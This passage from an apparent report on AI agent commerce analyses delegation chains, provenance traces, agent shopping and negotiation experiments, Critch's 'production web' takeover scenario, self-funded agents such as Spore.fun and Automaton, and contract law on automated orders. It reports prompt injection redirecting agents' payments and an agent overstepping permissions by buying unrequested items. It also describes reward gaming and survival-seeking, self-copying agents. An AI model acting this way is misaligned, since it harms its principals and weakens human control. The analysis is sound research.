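The standards database can verify the whole chain only if every company before it has passed the evidence along. This requires the owner's agent, the translation agent, the terminology service and the database itself to support the same protocol. If each has an 80% chance of supporting it, independently of the others, all four will do so in about 41% of chains. At 95%, the figure rises to 81%. But companies that already work together will tend to choose the same system, so verification should succeed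 more often than this among familiar partners and less often among strangers.

A break in the chain can go unnoticed. If the translation agent orders through plain x402 and adds nothing about its customer, the terminology service receives only a wallet address. It may then issue a token in its own company's name and pass that to the database. The database would receive a short, valid chain with a company at its root, and nothing in it would show that three earlier hops and a person were missing.

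Sellers can also create gaps by working efficiently. The translation agent might collect difficult words from ten customers and send them in one order, which then has ten origins. The Verified Execution Trace can be extended to work that splits and merges, so it could record this. The terminology service might also answer from a stored copy of an earlier lookup. The chair maker's request would then produce no order at the fourth hop, and the only trace at the database would lead to a previous customer.

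### What a trace gives away

The evidence that would verify the request for the standards database is also commercially sensitive. HDP signs its tokens but does not encrypt them, so every agent that handles one can read the owner's sentence about the Polish market. A company can remove her name before passing the token on, but the root signature covers the name, so the shortened token fails verification and is useful only as an audit record. Dalugoda advises using a meaningless identifier instead of a name from the start, and warns that tokens identifying people may count as personal data under European law.

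The Verified Execution Trace exposes more, because each agent receives all the earlier steps. For a 4-cent job, the terminology service would get the owner's task, her list of approved agents and the signed results of the agents before it. The owner would learn who supplies the translation company, and might buy from the terminology service directly next time. Translation companies therefore have a good reason to stay out of the system, and each one that stays out breaks the trace for every agent after it.

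An agent can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid permission without revealing what the permission contains. Otsuka and colleagues object that the checks still leave a pattern of who asked whom for proof, and when. The review found no system that lets investigators link these events while also keeping them unlinkable enough to protect privacy.

Companies could instead keep their own links and pass on only a hash of each. The standards database would show that an earlier record exists but not whose it is. If the foam turned out to be dangerous, an investigator could ask each company in turn for its record and check it against the hash. This is close to how investigators already follow invoices, and it would protect the translation company's customer list unless there was an investigation. But a hash cannot be turned back into the record it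 came from, so if even one company had deleted its files or gone out of business, the investigator could trace the request no further.

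## Does the last agent in the chain still serve what the person wanted?

A complete trace from the standards database back to the chair maker would prove that her request led to the lookup, but not that the lookup helped her. Surapani and colleagues describe the transitive delegation problem, in which each agent summarises the task for the next one, and the summary compresses, changes or omits some of the context. The last agent then acts on a valid credential, but its action is, in their words, "semantically detached from the original authorization".

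In one of their examples, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent, which has a valid credential, pays. The narrowing permissions described earlier would block this payment, because permission to read can't turn into permission to pay. They don't help when every agent stays within its permissions but the result still isn't what the user wanted, which can happen without any attacker.

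### Four orders for one report

Suppose the chair maker wants her report to help her decide whether to sell one model, padded with fire-resistant foam, to Polish offices. She doesn't mention this in her request because it seems obvious to her.

| Hop | Order | What the order leaves out | How the gap gets filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report on the Polish market for office chairs, by Friday | Which chair she wants to sell, and that fire rules could keep it out | Her agent plans a general survey with a page on regulations |
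| 2 | English versions of these 36 articles | What the report is for, and which articles matter most | The translation agent gives every article the same care |
| 3 | English equivalents for these 40 upholstery terms | That the articles are about office furniture | The terminology service picks the most common meaning of each term |
| 4 | The fire grade of this foam | Whether the foam goes into a home or an office | The database returns its default entry, for home furniture |

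The database's answer is correct for the order it received. In this version, nobody misreads an instruction, exceeds a budget or cheats, but the grade in the finished report is still wrong for an office chair.

Some omissions are sensible. The terminology service doesn't need 36 articles to look up 40 words, and the translation company has commercial reasons to say little about its customers. But whoever receives an incomplete order also decides the missing details, and a seller will tend to choose the ones that earn it more. If the owner's agent asks for "Polish sales figures" without naming a year or a product, the data seller can send its most expensive table and still have filled the order.

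Payment records don't restore what is missing from the person's request, because an x402 payment is tied only to the seller's terms. Zhang and colleagues discuss a proposal to record proof of the user's intent on a blockchain, so that others can check a payment against the constraints the user approved. That would help the chair maker only if she had thought to list office use as a constraint.

The original purpose can also end while the chain is still running. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as its fiftieth. If the chair maker decides on Wednesday morning to give up on Poland, an agent whose permission lasts until Thursday will keep buying translations.

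### How fast a purpose could get lost

Small losses add up along the chain. In a simple model where each hop keeps the purpose with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives n hops is 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.81 for the four hops in the chair example and 0.77 for five, and it drops below one half at the fourteenth hop.

If a check at every hop corrects four errors in five, the chance of losing the purpose at any one hop falls from 5% to 1%. The probability that the purpose survives five hops is then 0.95, and it stays above one half until the 69th hop.

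The 0.95 is assumed for illustration, and the model makes other strong assumptions. It treats a purpose as either intact or lost, although a report with one wrong foam grade may still be useful. It gives every hop the same reliability and importance, although a misunderstanding at the first hop affects all later work while one at the fourth affects a single term. It also assumes that errors are independent, that a lost purpose never returns and that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

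Errors are probably not independent, because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose 5% of requests contain a phrase that one model always misreads. Five agents built on that model will all misread the same 5%, so the last agent still serves the person's purpose 95% of the time, however long the chain is. That is better than the 77% expected if errors were independent, but a checker built on the same model won't catch any of them. The failures also affect many customers at once. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that heavy reliance on a few models creates a single point of failure from which disruptions can spread.

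Later agents can also repair earlier mistakes. The terminology service might notice that its 40 words include "armrest" and "swivel base", infer that the customer makes office chairs and ask the database for the right entry. If each later hop has a one in five chance of restoring a lost purpose, the probability that the purpose is intact after five hops is 0.85, and it never falls below 0.80 however long the chain is. But this repair depends on clues in the order, and an order for a single word gives the next agent nothing to infer from.

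### Agents that take the first offer

Experiments with buying agents show what can go wrong at a single step in the chain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one.

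The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase succeeded only if it met every requirement, and a successful purchase scored a fixed value minus the price. This makes it much easier to measure whether a purchase served the customer's purpose than whether a market report did, since the chair maker may not know what she needs until she reads the report.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted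 all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

One cause may be that agents accept offers too quickly. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. This benefited the business that answered fastest, whatever it charged. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If that was also true here, customers lost nothing in the test when the agent took the first offer. But they would lose money in a market where a better offer arrives a few seconds later, and sellers who know about this bias can profit by replying quickly.

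The researchers also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and hidden instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. The more capable models were generally better at resisting manipulation, but in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 still accepted the first proposal every time.

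Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by their agents, because nothing in the set-up gave those agents interests of their own. So a purchase can serve the seller even when the customer's agent has no motive to betray them.

### Agents that give away the budget

Haggling adds other ways to fail. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller for 50 products, at five budget levels from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price, stay within budget and keep the budget secret unless it was necessary to reveal it. A negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

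Buyer agents running on GPT-4o mini accepted a price above their budget 0.36% of the time, the lowest rate, while those running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so 11.76% of the time, the highest. Newer models weren't always better at staying within budget, since GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each exceeded it between 2% and 3% of the time. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, where the right decision was often not to buy. A spending limit enforced outside the model would have stopped all of these purchases.

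Some buyer agents with generous budgets told the seller their budget early on when asked. The seller then raised its price toward that figure, and the buyer paid more than the list price. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models avoided this mistake, while the other four models overpaid to some degree.

Buyers with more money also bargained less, and tended to accept once the price was within budget. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across the budget levels, partly because buyers with small budgets can only afford deals at a large discount. The pattern still matters to the chair maker because she meant her $200 as a ceiling, and an agent that stops looking for savings once the price is below that will waste her money.

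The quality of the other side's agent mattered too. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and compared its matches against weaker models with a match between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers gave up about 7% to 14% of the price. These percentages are rough because they come from 39 cases that every pairing completed and use wholesale costs that GPT-4o estimated. They suggest that when both sides delegate, the outcome partly reflects who could afford the better model.

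### Trading for colleagues

Anthropic tried something similar with real possessions. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office traded with one another through Claude agents, each with a $100 budget paid in gift cards. The agents listed the items, bargained and closed the deals without human intervention, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. In an earlier trial, Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the office instead of shopping for one person.

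ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that, before trading began, Claude interviewed the participants about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their target prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. An interview like this can record preferences that a price ceiling leaves out. The chair maker might have mentioned the foam if her agent had asked what could stop her from selling in Poland.

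One question in Anthropic's *Project Deal* was whether agents could work out what people want and make deals those people would be happy with. This is close to the purpose reading, and asking people afterwards tests it better than comparing each purchase with written conditions. But the participants were colleagues trading directly through their own agents, whereas an agent three hops away from a person has nobody to interview and only another agent's order to work from.

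None of these trials followed an order through several suppliers. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending their market to supply chains, with agents that both buy and sell. Laws and colleagues used teams of agents, but they were testing an auditor, not whether the work kept its purpose. Multiplying the error rates from the shopping experiments would give a poor estimate for a chain, because those rates combine search, bargaining and manipulation, and some of the errors would disappear if the next agent asked a question.

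### More capable models and their limits

Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of the same Qwen model, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. All the models in these shopping experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

A more capable agent may also exceed the permissions its owner gave it while trying hard to finish the job. For instance, it might try to improve its report by buying a fire-safety certificate that the chair maker never asked for.

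Newer models therefore won't necessarily solve the problem. Understanding a vague request and respecting its limits are different abilities, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Surapani and colleagues add that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and models sometimes learn to score well on it in ways that defeat that aim. They conclude that something outside the model should make the final decision about permission. That is good advice for permissions, but an outside program can't check whether a purchase serves a purpose that nobody wrote down.

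### Remedies in "Intelligent AI Delegation"

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for delegation, covering how agents divide a task, choose a supplier, monitor the work and accept the result. The framework is an untested design, but several parts directly address the loss of the person's purpose.

Under "contract-first decomposition", an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the result precisely, and otherwise should split the task into smaller pieces until it can. The owner's agent could check that all 36 articles came back and that the figures in each match the Polish original. It would have more trouble checking whether the articles help her decide about one chair. Splitting the translation job further wouldn't make relevance any easier to judge, and each additional order could drop context.

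For longer chains, the framework makes each agent responsible for checking its own supplier. The translation agent would check the terminology service's work and send the owner's agent a short signed report on it along with the articles. The owner's agent would then have to judge only whether the translation agent is good at checking, perhaps with the help of a certificate from an outside body, and would not have to inspect companies it doesn't know.

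The weak point is the standard each agent applies. The translation agent can truthfully report that all 40 terms came back with a quality score of 0.87 without detecting that one of them decides whether a chair can go on sale. The signatures in the tracing schemes described earlier prove who made each assessment, but a chain of honest assessments can still leave out the owner's main question.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to notice when an order is ambiguous and to ask about it more often. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so in a long chain each one may pass a small misunderstanding to the next.

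In the chair example, this would work well. The terminology service asks whether the foam is for homes or offices, the translation agent can't answer and passes the question up, and the owner's agent answers "offices" without disturbing her. Questions that only she can answer would interrupt her, and too many would bring back consent exhaustion, so the framework reserves interruptions for high stakes or real uncertainty. An agent can apply that rule only if it recognises its own uncertainty, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence.

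They propose a stricter stop for long chains, called a "liability firebreak". At agreed points, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything its suppliers do or halt and ask the person for new authority. If it halts, the chair maker can restate what she wants. The translation company would have a reason to care about mistakes further down the chain if it accepted responsibility for them, though a company that charges $36 can't credibly insure a large furniture order.

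Other designs turn parts of this into software. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, uses the framework's requirements as a guide. It combines eight fixed policy checks with a queue for human review and commitments that both parties sign. The fixed checks can apply rules that somebody has already written. The review queue is more promising for the foam, as long as something in the order prompts a review.

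### How human supply chains cope

One reply is that human suppliers rarely know the final purpose either, and with a good specification they don't need to. A chair maker doesn't tell her foam supplier about the office workers who will sit on her chairs. She orders foam of a certain thickness, density and fire grade, inspects some of what arrives, and changes supplier if the quality drops.

This reply is largely right. The purpose reading requires the work to serve what the person wanted, but the last agent doesn't have to know what that was. A database lookup with "office furniture" in the order would have served the chair maker even if the database's owner had never heard of her or of Poland.

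Agents can copy all three human methods. For inspection, *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the payment and the delivered work in escrow while an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. A draft Ethereum standard from March 2026 gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Its designers cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in trades between agents without escrow or verification. An evaluator helps when the buyer can't judge the work, but it can be compromised. It also checks the work only against the agreed terms, so if those omit office use, it will approve the wrong foam grade.

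Reputation works better for cheap, repeated services. A rating company could test the terminology service on 100 words with known answers for 10 cents, at a tenth of a cent per word. If the service gets 5% of words wrong, the test will almost certainly find at least one error, and every customer can use the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate a general score by accepting only easy jobs, so they suggest signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. The translation agent in the chair example would earn an excellent credential for translating newspaper prose but a poor one for upholstery.

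The comparison with human supply chains is weakest on specifications. The chair maker and her foam factory have probably refined theirs over years, as they learned from bad deliveries what to include. An agent writes a new specification for each job in seconds, often for a supplier it will never use again, and any omissions may go unnoticed. Checking every order as carefully as a delivery of foam would cost more than most of the orders. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, and would let short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results skip the full procedure. The stakes of the 4-cent terminology check depend on what the owner will do with the answer, which the agent placing the order may not know, so the low price isn't enough to show that the check belongs in this group.

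A buyer can also benefit when suppliers down the chain don't know what their work is for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone with a harmful aim can split the work into harmless-looking orders, so that no supplier sees enough to refuse. The work then serves what the person wanted, which satisfies the purpose reading. A supplier that wants to avoid taking part needs to know something about the final use, just as a chemicals dealer asks certain customers what they plan to make.

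The chair maker's agent could attach two or three conditions to every order, such as "for office furniture" and "current Polish rules apply", and require each supplier to copy them into its own orders. This would help her more than a full account of her plans, while revealing little about who she is and adding almost nothing to the cost. She would still have to tell her agent at the start that the foam matters.

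## When would purchases between machines stop depending on human demand?

The standards database is paid its 2 cents even if it returns the wrong foam grade, so a sale can fail the purpose reading and still pass the dependence reading, which holds if the work would stop without human demand. We can't tell from a single order whether it would stop, because that depends on the market as a whole.

### One request and 780 further orders

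Counting orders also doesn't show whether purchases still depend on human demand. Suppose the owner's $200 request leads to five orders, each of those leads to five more, and so on for four hops, with every agent spending 60% of its income on its five suppliers.

| Step | Orders | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| One hop later | 5 | $24 | $120 |
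| Two hops later | 25 | $2.88 | $72 |
| Three hops later | 125 | 35 cents | $43.20 |
| Four hops later | 625 | 4 cents | $25.92 |

A person made only one of these 781 requests (0.13%), but that request led to the other 780. Her payment makes up 43% of the $461 that changes hands. Each agent passes on only part of what it receives, so the total would never exceed $500, even if the chain were endless.

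Ordinary industry works the same way. The chair maker buys foam, the foam factory buys chemicals, and the chemical plant buys gas and pumps. Economists distinguish final demand, which is purchases for the buyer's own use, from derived demand, which is purchases made to supply someone else. Even if all of the gas company's customers are businesses, it still depends on final demand, because its sales to the chemical plant fall when people buy fewer chairs.

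### A model of sales and human demand

The 60% figure also gives a simple model of the whole market. Let d be what people spend on AI services in a month, including what they spend through businesses such as the chair company. Let x be total sales of AI services, including sales between agents. If each dollar of sales requires 60 cents of other AI services, then

x = 0.6x + d, so x = d/0.4

Each dollar that people spend produces $2.50 in sales. Of each sales dollar, 40 cents goes to owners, staff, landlords, tax offices and suppliers outside the AI sector, such as power companies.

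Now suppose agents spend a share s of those 40 cents on services for themselves. They might buy upgrades, run extra copies or research markets for projects that no customer ordered. Then

x = 0.6x + 0.4sx + d, so x = d/(0.4(1 − s))

The last column below shows how much of the market would be left if people stopped buying. A round is the time an agent takes to spend what it has earned.

| Share agents spend on themselves (s) | Sales per dollar of human demand | People's share of sales | Sales left ten rounds after people stop buying |
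|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | $5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | $25 | 4% | 66% |
| 0.99 | $250 | 0.4% | 96% |
| 1 | No stable level | No stable share | 100% |

For any s below 1, sales eventually fall to zero if human demand does. At s = 0.99, people make only 0.4% of the purchases by value, but the market still depends on them completely. Without them, it would take about 173 rounds to lose half its sales. That is about six months if a round lasts a day, and 43 years if it lasts a quarter of a year. Over those 43 years, an observer could easily mistake the market for an independent one.

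At s = 1 the equation becomes x = x + d. If people buy nothing (d = 0), any level of sales satisfies it, so the loop can keep running at whatever size it has reached. If people still buy, sales rise by d every round, because money enters the loop and none leaves.

The model leaves out changing prices, loans and savings. Savings matter most here, because an agent with money saved can keep buying after its last customer has left.

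### What a closed loop would require

In the formula, 0.4(1 − s) is the share of each sales dollar that leaves the loop. Sales settle at the level where the money leaving equals the money people put in. Purchases between machines can therefore stop depending on human demand only if the machines stop paying people.

That condition is hard to meet, because AI services run on electricity, chips and land that somebody owns. If these account for 10 cents of every sales dollar and the money goes to people, s cannot exceed 0.75 and total sales cannot exceed ten times human demand. At 1 cent per dollar, the limit rises to a hundred times human demand.

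For s to reach 1, a power company would have to spend everything it earns from agents on things that machines supply, such as turbines from automated factories, and nothing on wages, dividends or taxes. The same would apply to the turbine factories, the chip makers and the mines that supply both. Land would be a harder case because a landlord has few costs and can spend most of the rent on herself. The machines would have to own the land, occupy it without paying or find a landlord who spends none of the rent on herself. An agent that stole its computing power would also avoid this requirement for as long as nobody caught it.

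Automation alone doesn't make purchases between machines independent of human demand. A power station without staff still has shareholders, who can spend their dividends on holidays. The case is harder to judge when shareholders reinvest every dollar in more power stations and data centres. Money then circulates among machines almost as if s were 1, although people own everything. Those investments still depend on human demand if their owners expect to enjoy the proceeds later. The owners can also start taking money out whenever they like, which nobody could do if the machines owned themselves.

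Some x402 wallets already send money in circles without any customers. This is not a closed loop in the same sense, because the payments buy nothing and so involve no power company or chip maker.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how a closed loop might form. In his story, management software becomes so good that managers let it run their staff, and firms that don't automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, forming a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. The web includes suppliers, such as those of land and power, that would otherwise take money out of the loop.

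For a long time people have little to complain about, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, so regulators have no case. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity "or merely appeasing" it. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims don't include human survival, they rely on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The web of companies then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

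People keep buying from the companies through most of this story, even after the companies no longer need their business. So neither continued human purchases nor a majority of machine orders shows whether a market still depends on people.

Critch tells the story in four versions. In one, software engineering is automated before management. In another, banks automate too and keep up with the companies, but countries compete for business by relaxing their rules. In the fastest, organisations that run as software on a blockchain bring about the same end within a few years. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Competitive pressure to produce works the same way, so correcting or closing one company would not stop it. Critch also cites an earlier version of the idea, the blogger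 Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that run without people and gradually come to disregard human values.

In the forum discussion of the post, critics objected that the story presupposes misaligned firms, meaning firms whose AI systems don't do what their owners want. They argued that competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why the owners never receive the proceeds. An aligned company could be as automated as its rivals, trade as fast and still pay its shareholders when they asked. If clean air ran short, its AI would work to secure some for them.

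The critics also thought that looking after people would put a company at only a small competitive disadvantage. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner reinvests. If owners on average reinvest 99% and one owner reinvests only 95%, she spends five times as much of her income on herself as the average owner. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, she will still have about 69% of her original share of it.

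The reply was that alignment comes in degrees, and competition can reduce it. An automated chief executive starts out checking in regularly with its board. Because these meetings slow the company down and rivals hold fewer of them, the board tells the system to consult it less. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all of them stopped cutting back on consultation, but they fail to agree. On this account, research on bargaining between AI-run companies would help more than further work on making each system obey its owner.

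The critics were not persuaded. They considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. One of them added that a few governments are powerful enough to impose a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments in time.

Part of this dispute is over what to call a system that follows instructions its owner will regret. The more practical disagreement is about whether owners would still be able to take money and resources out. The critics are right that trade among machines, however large, does not remove that ability. But the reply describes a way owners could lose it without any machine disobeying an order, since a board that has stopped meeting may no longer know enough to decide on a dividend. Neither side had data, because no company in 2021 was close to being this automated.

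### Agents that pay their own way

Much smaller experiments began a few years later. A self-funded agent pays its running costs out of what it earns. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The expected revenue over some period has to cover the costs of running the AI model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. This condition is much weaker than s = 1. A translation agent with plenty of human customers could meet it for years without needing its owner's money, but it would still depend on human demand and would shut down if those customers left.

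Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey set up as performance art, was an early example of an agent with its own money. Hu and Rong (2025) recount in *Spore in the Wild* that it posted provocative messages on X and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Speculators valued GOAT, a memecoin associated with the chatbot, at up to $1 billion. Neither the chatbot's audience nor Andreessen was buying a service in the ordinary sense.

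Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, turned this into a system. Each agent issues a memecoin on the Solana blockchain, promotes it on X, and uses the proceeds to pay for its own computing. The agent and its wallet key run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. If the coin's total valuation reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin doesn't reach that valuation within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

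The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, and by May 2025 all of them were gone. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. That is the best evidence in these cases that an agent covered its costs, though Hu and Rong don't give its income and expenses. All of its income depended on people gambling on coins. One descendant, Adam, posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its children, but human traders were paying for Adam's computing at the time.

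The agents also depended on people in other ways. Traders known as snipers, some of them bots, bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, which ruined several launches until the developers rewrote the launch procedure. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number for some kinds of automated access. The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent.

Ordinary work has paid less. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder. They also cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour for running an agent on the model MiniMax-M2.5. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, a little less than the agent's reported earnings. But the blogging agent may have used a more expensive model, and one good week doesn't show that it could keep covering its costs.

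An agent that writes the blog samiopenlife reports a much worse result, which nobody has verified. In 79 days it spent $2,370 ($30 a day) and earned $50, so somebody else must have supplied nearly all the money. It tried five ways to earn a living, including articles for two Japanese technology sites and bids on a marketplace for agents. One site suspended its account, the other limited how often it could post, and the marketplace rejected every bid. After 40 days it had no working source of income. A better model might write better articles and still not get the account back.

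These two accounts also show how long savings can hide a loss of demand. At $30 a day, the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would last more than ten years with no further income.

Automaton, an open-source project by a developer called Sigil, makes survival an AI agent's explicit aim. Sigil describes an agent that pays for its own computing, improves and copies itself, and stops existing if it cannot pay. COAI Research's *Position* treats the project as a step toward gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over the work that others once needed them for. The concern is reasonable, but Sigil's description of what the software is meant to do isn't evidence that any copy has covered its costs. Sigil also reports buying more servers for the cloud service behind the project, so a person was still paying for the machines.

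Qu and colleagues call the lack of proof an evidence gap. Benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks, but they mostly test tasks in isolation, whereas a self-funded agent has to keep finding customers. According to their review, most existing agents with wallets rely on a single source of income, typically memecoins. None of the cases above involves an agent that supported itself by selling to other agents, as a closed loop would require.

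It also matters how an agent's earnings are divided. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps one wallet for itself and sends part of its surplus to another that it shares with its developer. They expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent ones, because developers want to be paid. Any share that the developer spends on herself keeps s below 1. An agent that hires people for physical errands, which some websites already allow, also returns money to people. The money-maximisers that Drexler warned about would be closer to a closed loop if they reinvested everything they earned.

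Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes removing people from the payments. Agents would rent graphics processors from strangers, negotiate electricity prices directly with producers, and pay both in cryptocurrency they had earned. Xu calls these arrangements "closed loops", but they are closed only in that no person has to hold a bank account for the agent. The electricity producer can spend the money on anything, so the agents still need new income. Xu also accepts that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, and that someone outside has to give them their goals. A person could give an agent the goal of staying in business, and Automaton's design comes close to that.

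### How separate should an agent economy be?

The production web scenario ends badly because people lose control of a self-contained economy. Researchers at Google DeepMind nonetheless argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) for keeping agents' markets partly separate from human ones, to protect people from problems in the agents' markets. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. They classify these economies by whether anyone designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside affect the outside world and vice versa.

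| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed it | Agents trade in ordinary markets alongside people | Practical obstacles happen to keep agents and people from trading |
| Somebody designed it | A supervised agent market with controlled links to ordinary money | A sealed market for experiments |

They expect the top left combination by default, since no one has to decide on it. Its main danger is contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices, faster than people could react. If thousands of purchasing agents reacted to one another in the same way, the chair maker might be unable to rent computing power at a reasonable price, even though nothing in her own business had changed.

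Sealing the agents off completely would prevent this, but a fully sealed economy "would be useless" because agents could not serve anyone outside it. In the demand model, d would be zero by design. Tomašev and colleagues therefore look for partial insulation, such as a separate currency for agents that people could exchange for ordinary money under some human supervision.

In the production web, by contrast, the companies' move to a digital currency is one of the steps by which people lose control. The important factor is who runs the exchange and keeps the records. If all human spending on AI services had to pass through a supervised exchange, its operators could measure d directly, which is impossible with x402. They could also see whether trade among agents fell when people spent less. If agents could earn and spend the currency without using the exchange, the operators would see only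 the money entering and leaving the market.

*Virtual Agent Economies* includes two other ideas that would tie agents' income to people, although it presents them as ways to reward good work and share resources fairly. Under one, agents earn credit according to how much they contributed to a result that a user receives. The terminology service would get credit through the translation agent, which would get it through the owner's agent. Agents that worked only for one another would produce no such result and so earn nothing. Contributions would be hard to measure, because somebody has to decide how much of the market report's value came from 40 words.

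The other idea, which builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on equality, gives every user the same amount of agent currency at the start. Their agents then bid for shared resources such as computing power, and nobody should end up preferring another person's bundle to their own. If these allowances were the only source of new currency, all spending could be traced to a user's allowance. Agents could still save currency and spend it after their users had lost interest, so it might also need an expiry date, which the proposal doesn't include. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need another way to take part.

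No single company can set the permeability of the whole economy. If the translation company accepted only a supervised agent currency, the chair maker's agent could pay a competitor in dollars instead. A boundary would require many firms to adopt it together or a law that mandated it. Tomašev and colleagues think an undesigned, permeable economy is more likely because coordination is difficult.

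## Who is legally the buyer when an agent orders?

Even in a market that depends entirely on human demand, a customer may have nobody to complain to. The answerability reading requires an identifiable person or firm that answers for the work and can stop it. Contract law partly meets this requirement through attribution, the rule that an order placed by software counts as the act of the person or company using it. The software itself has no obligations under the contract, because in law it can't own money or make promises. The rule is older than AI agents, because companies have long let stock-control programs reorder parts without anyone checking.

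### Orders that nobody reviewed

The main American law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for any program, however simple, that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract for something as small as a 4-cent terminology check, even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms.

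Section 14 establishes that there is a contract, but not who the parties are. Their identity follows from section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and from the drafters' official comments, which describe an electronic agent as a tool of whoever employs it. According to the comments, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine, even though nobody at the translation company intended to buy these forty words. This is close to the loose version of the origin reading, in which installing an agent counts as a request for everything it does afterwards.

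The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. A model law is a template that countries can enact with changes. According to the UN Information Service (2024), this one covers AI, smart contracts and transactions between machines, and supplements older UN texts on electronic commerce that more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted. The published version includes the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on the law.

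UNCITRAL defines an automated system as one that can act without a person's review, and the system may be non-deterministic, so that the same input can lead to different outputs. This definition includes agents built on language models. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. Article 7 attributes each step by whatever procedure the buyer and seller have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the step to the person who uses the system for that purpose, who cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

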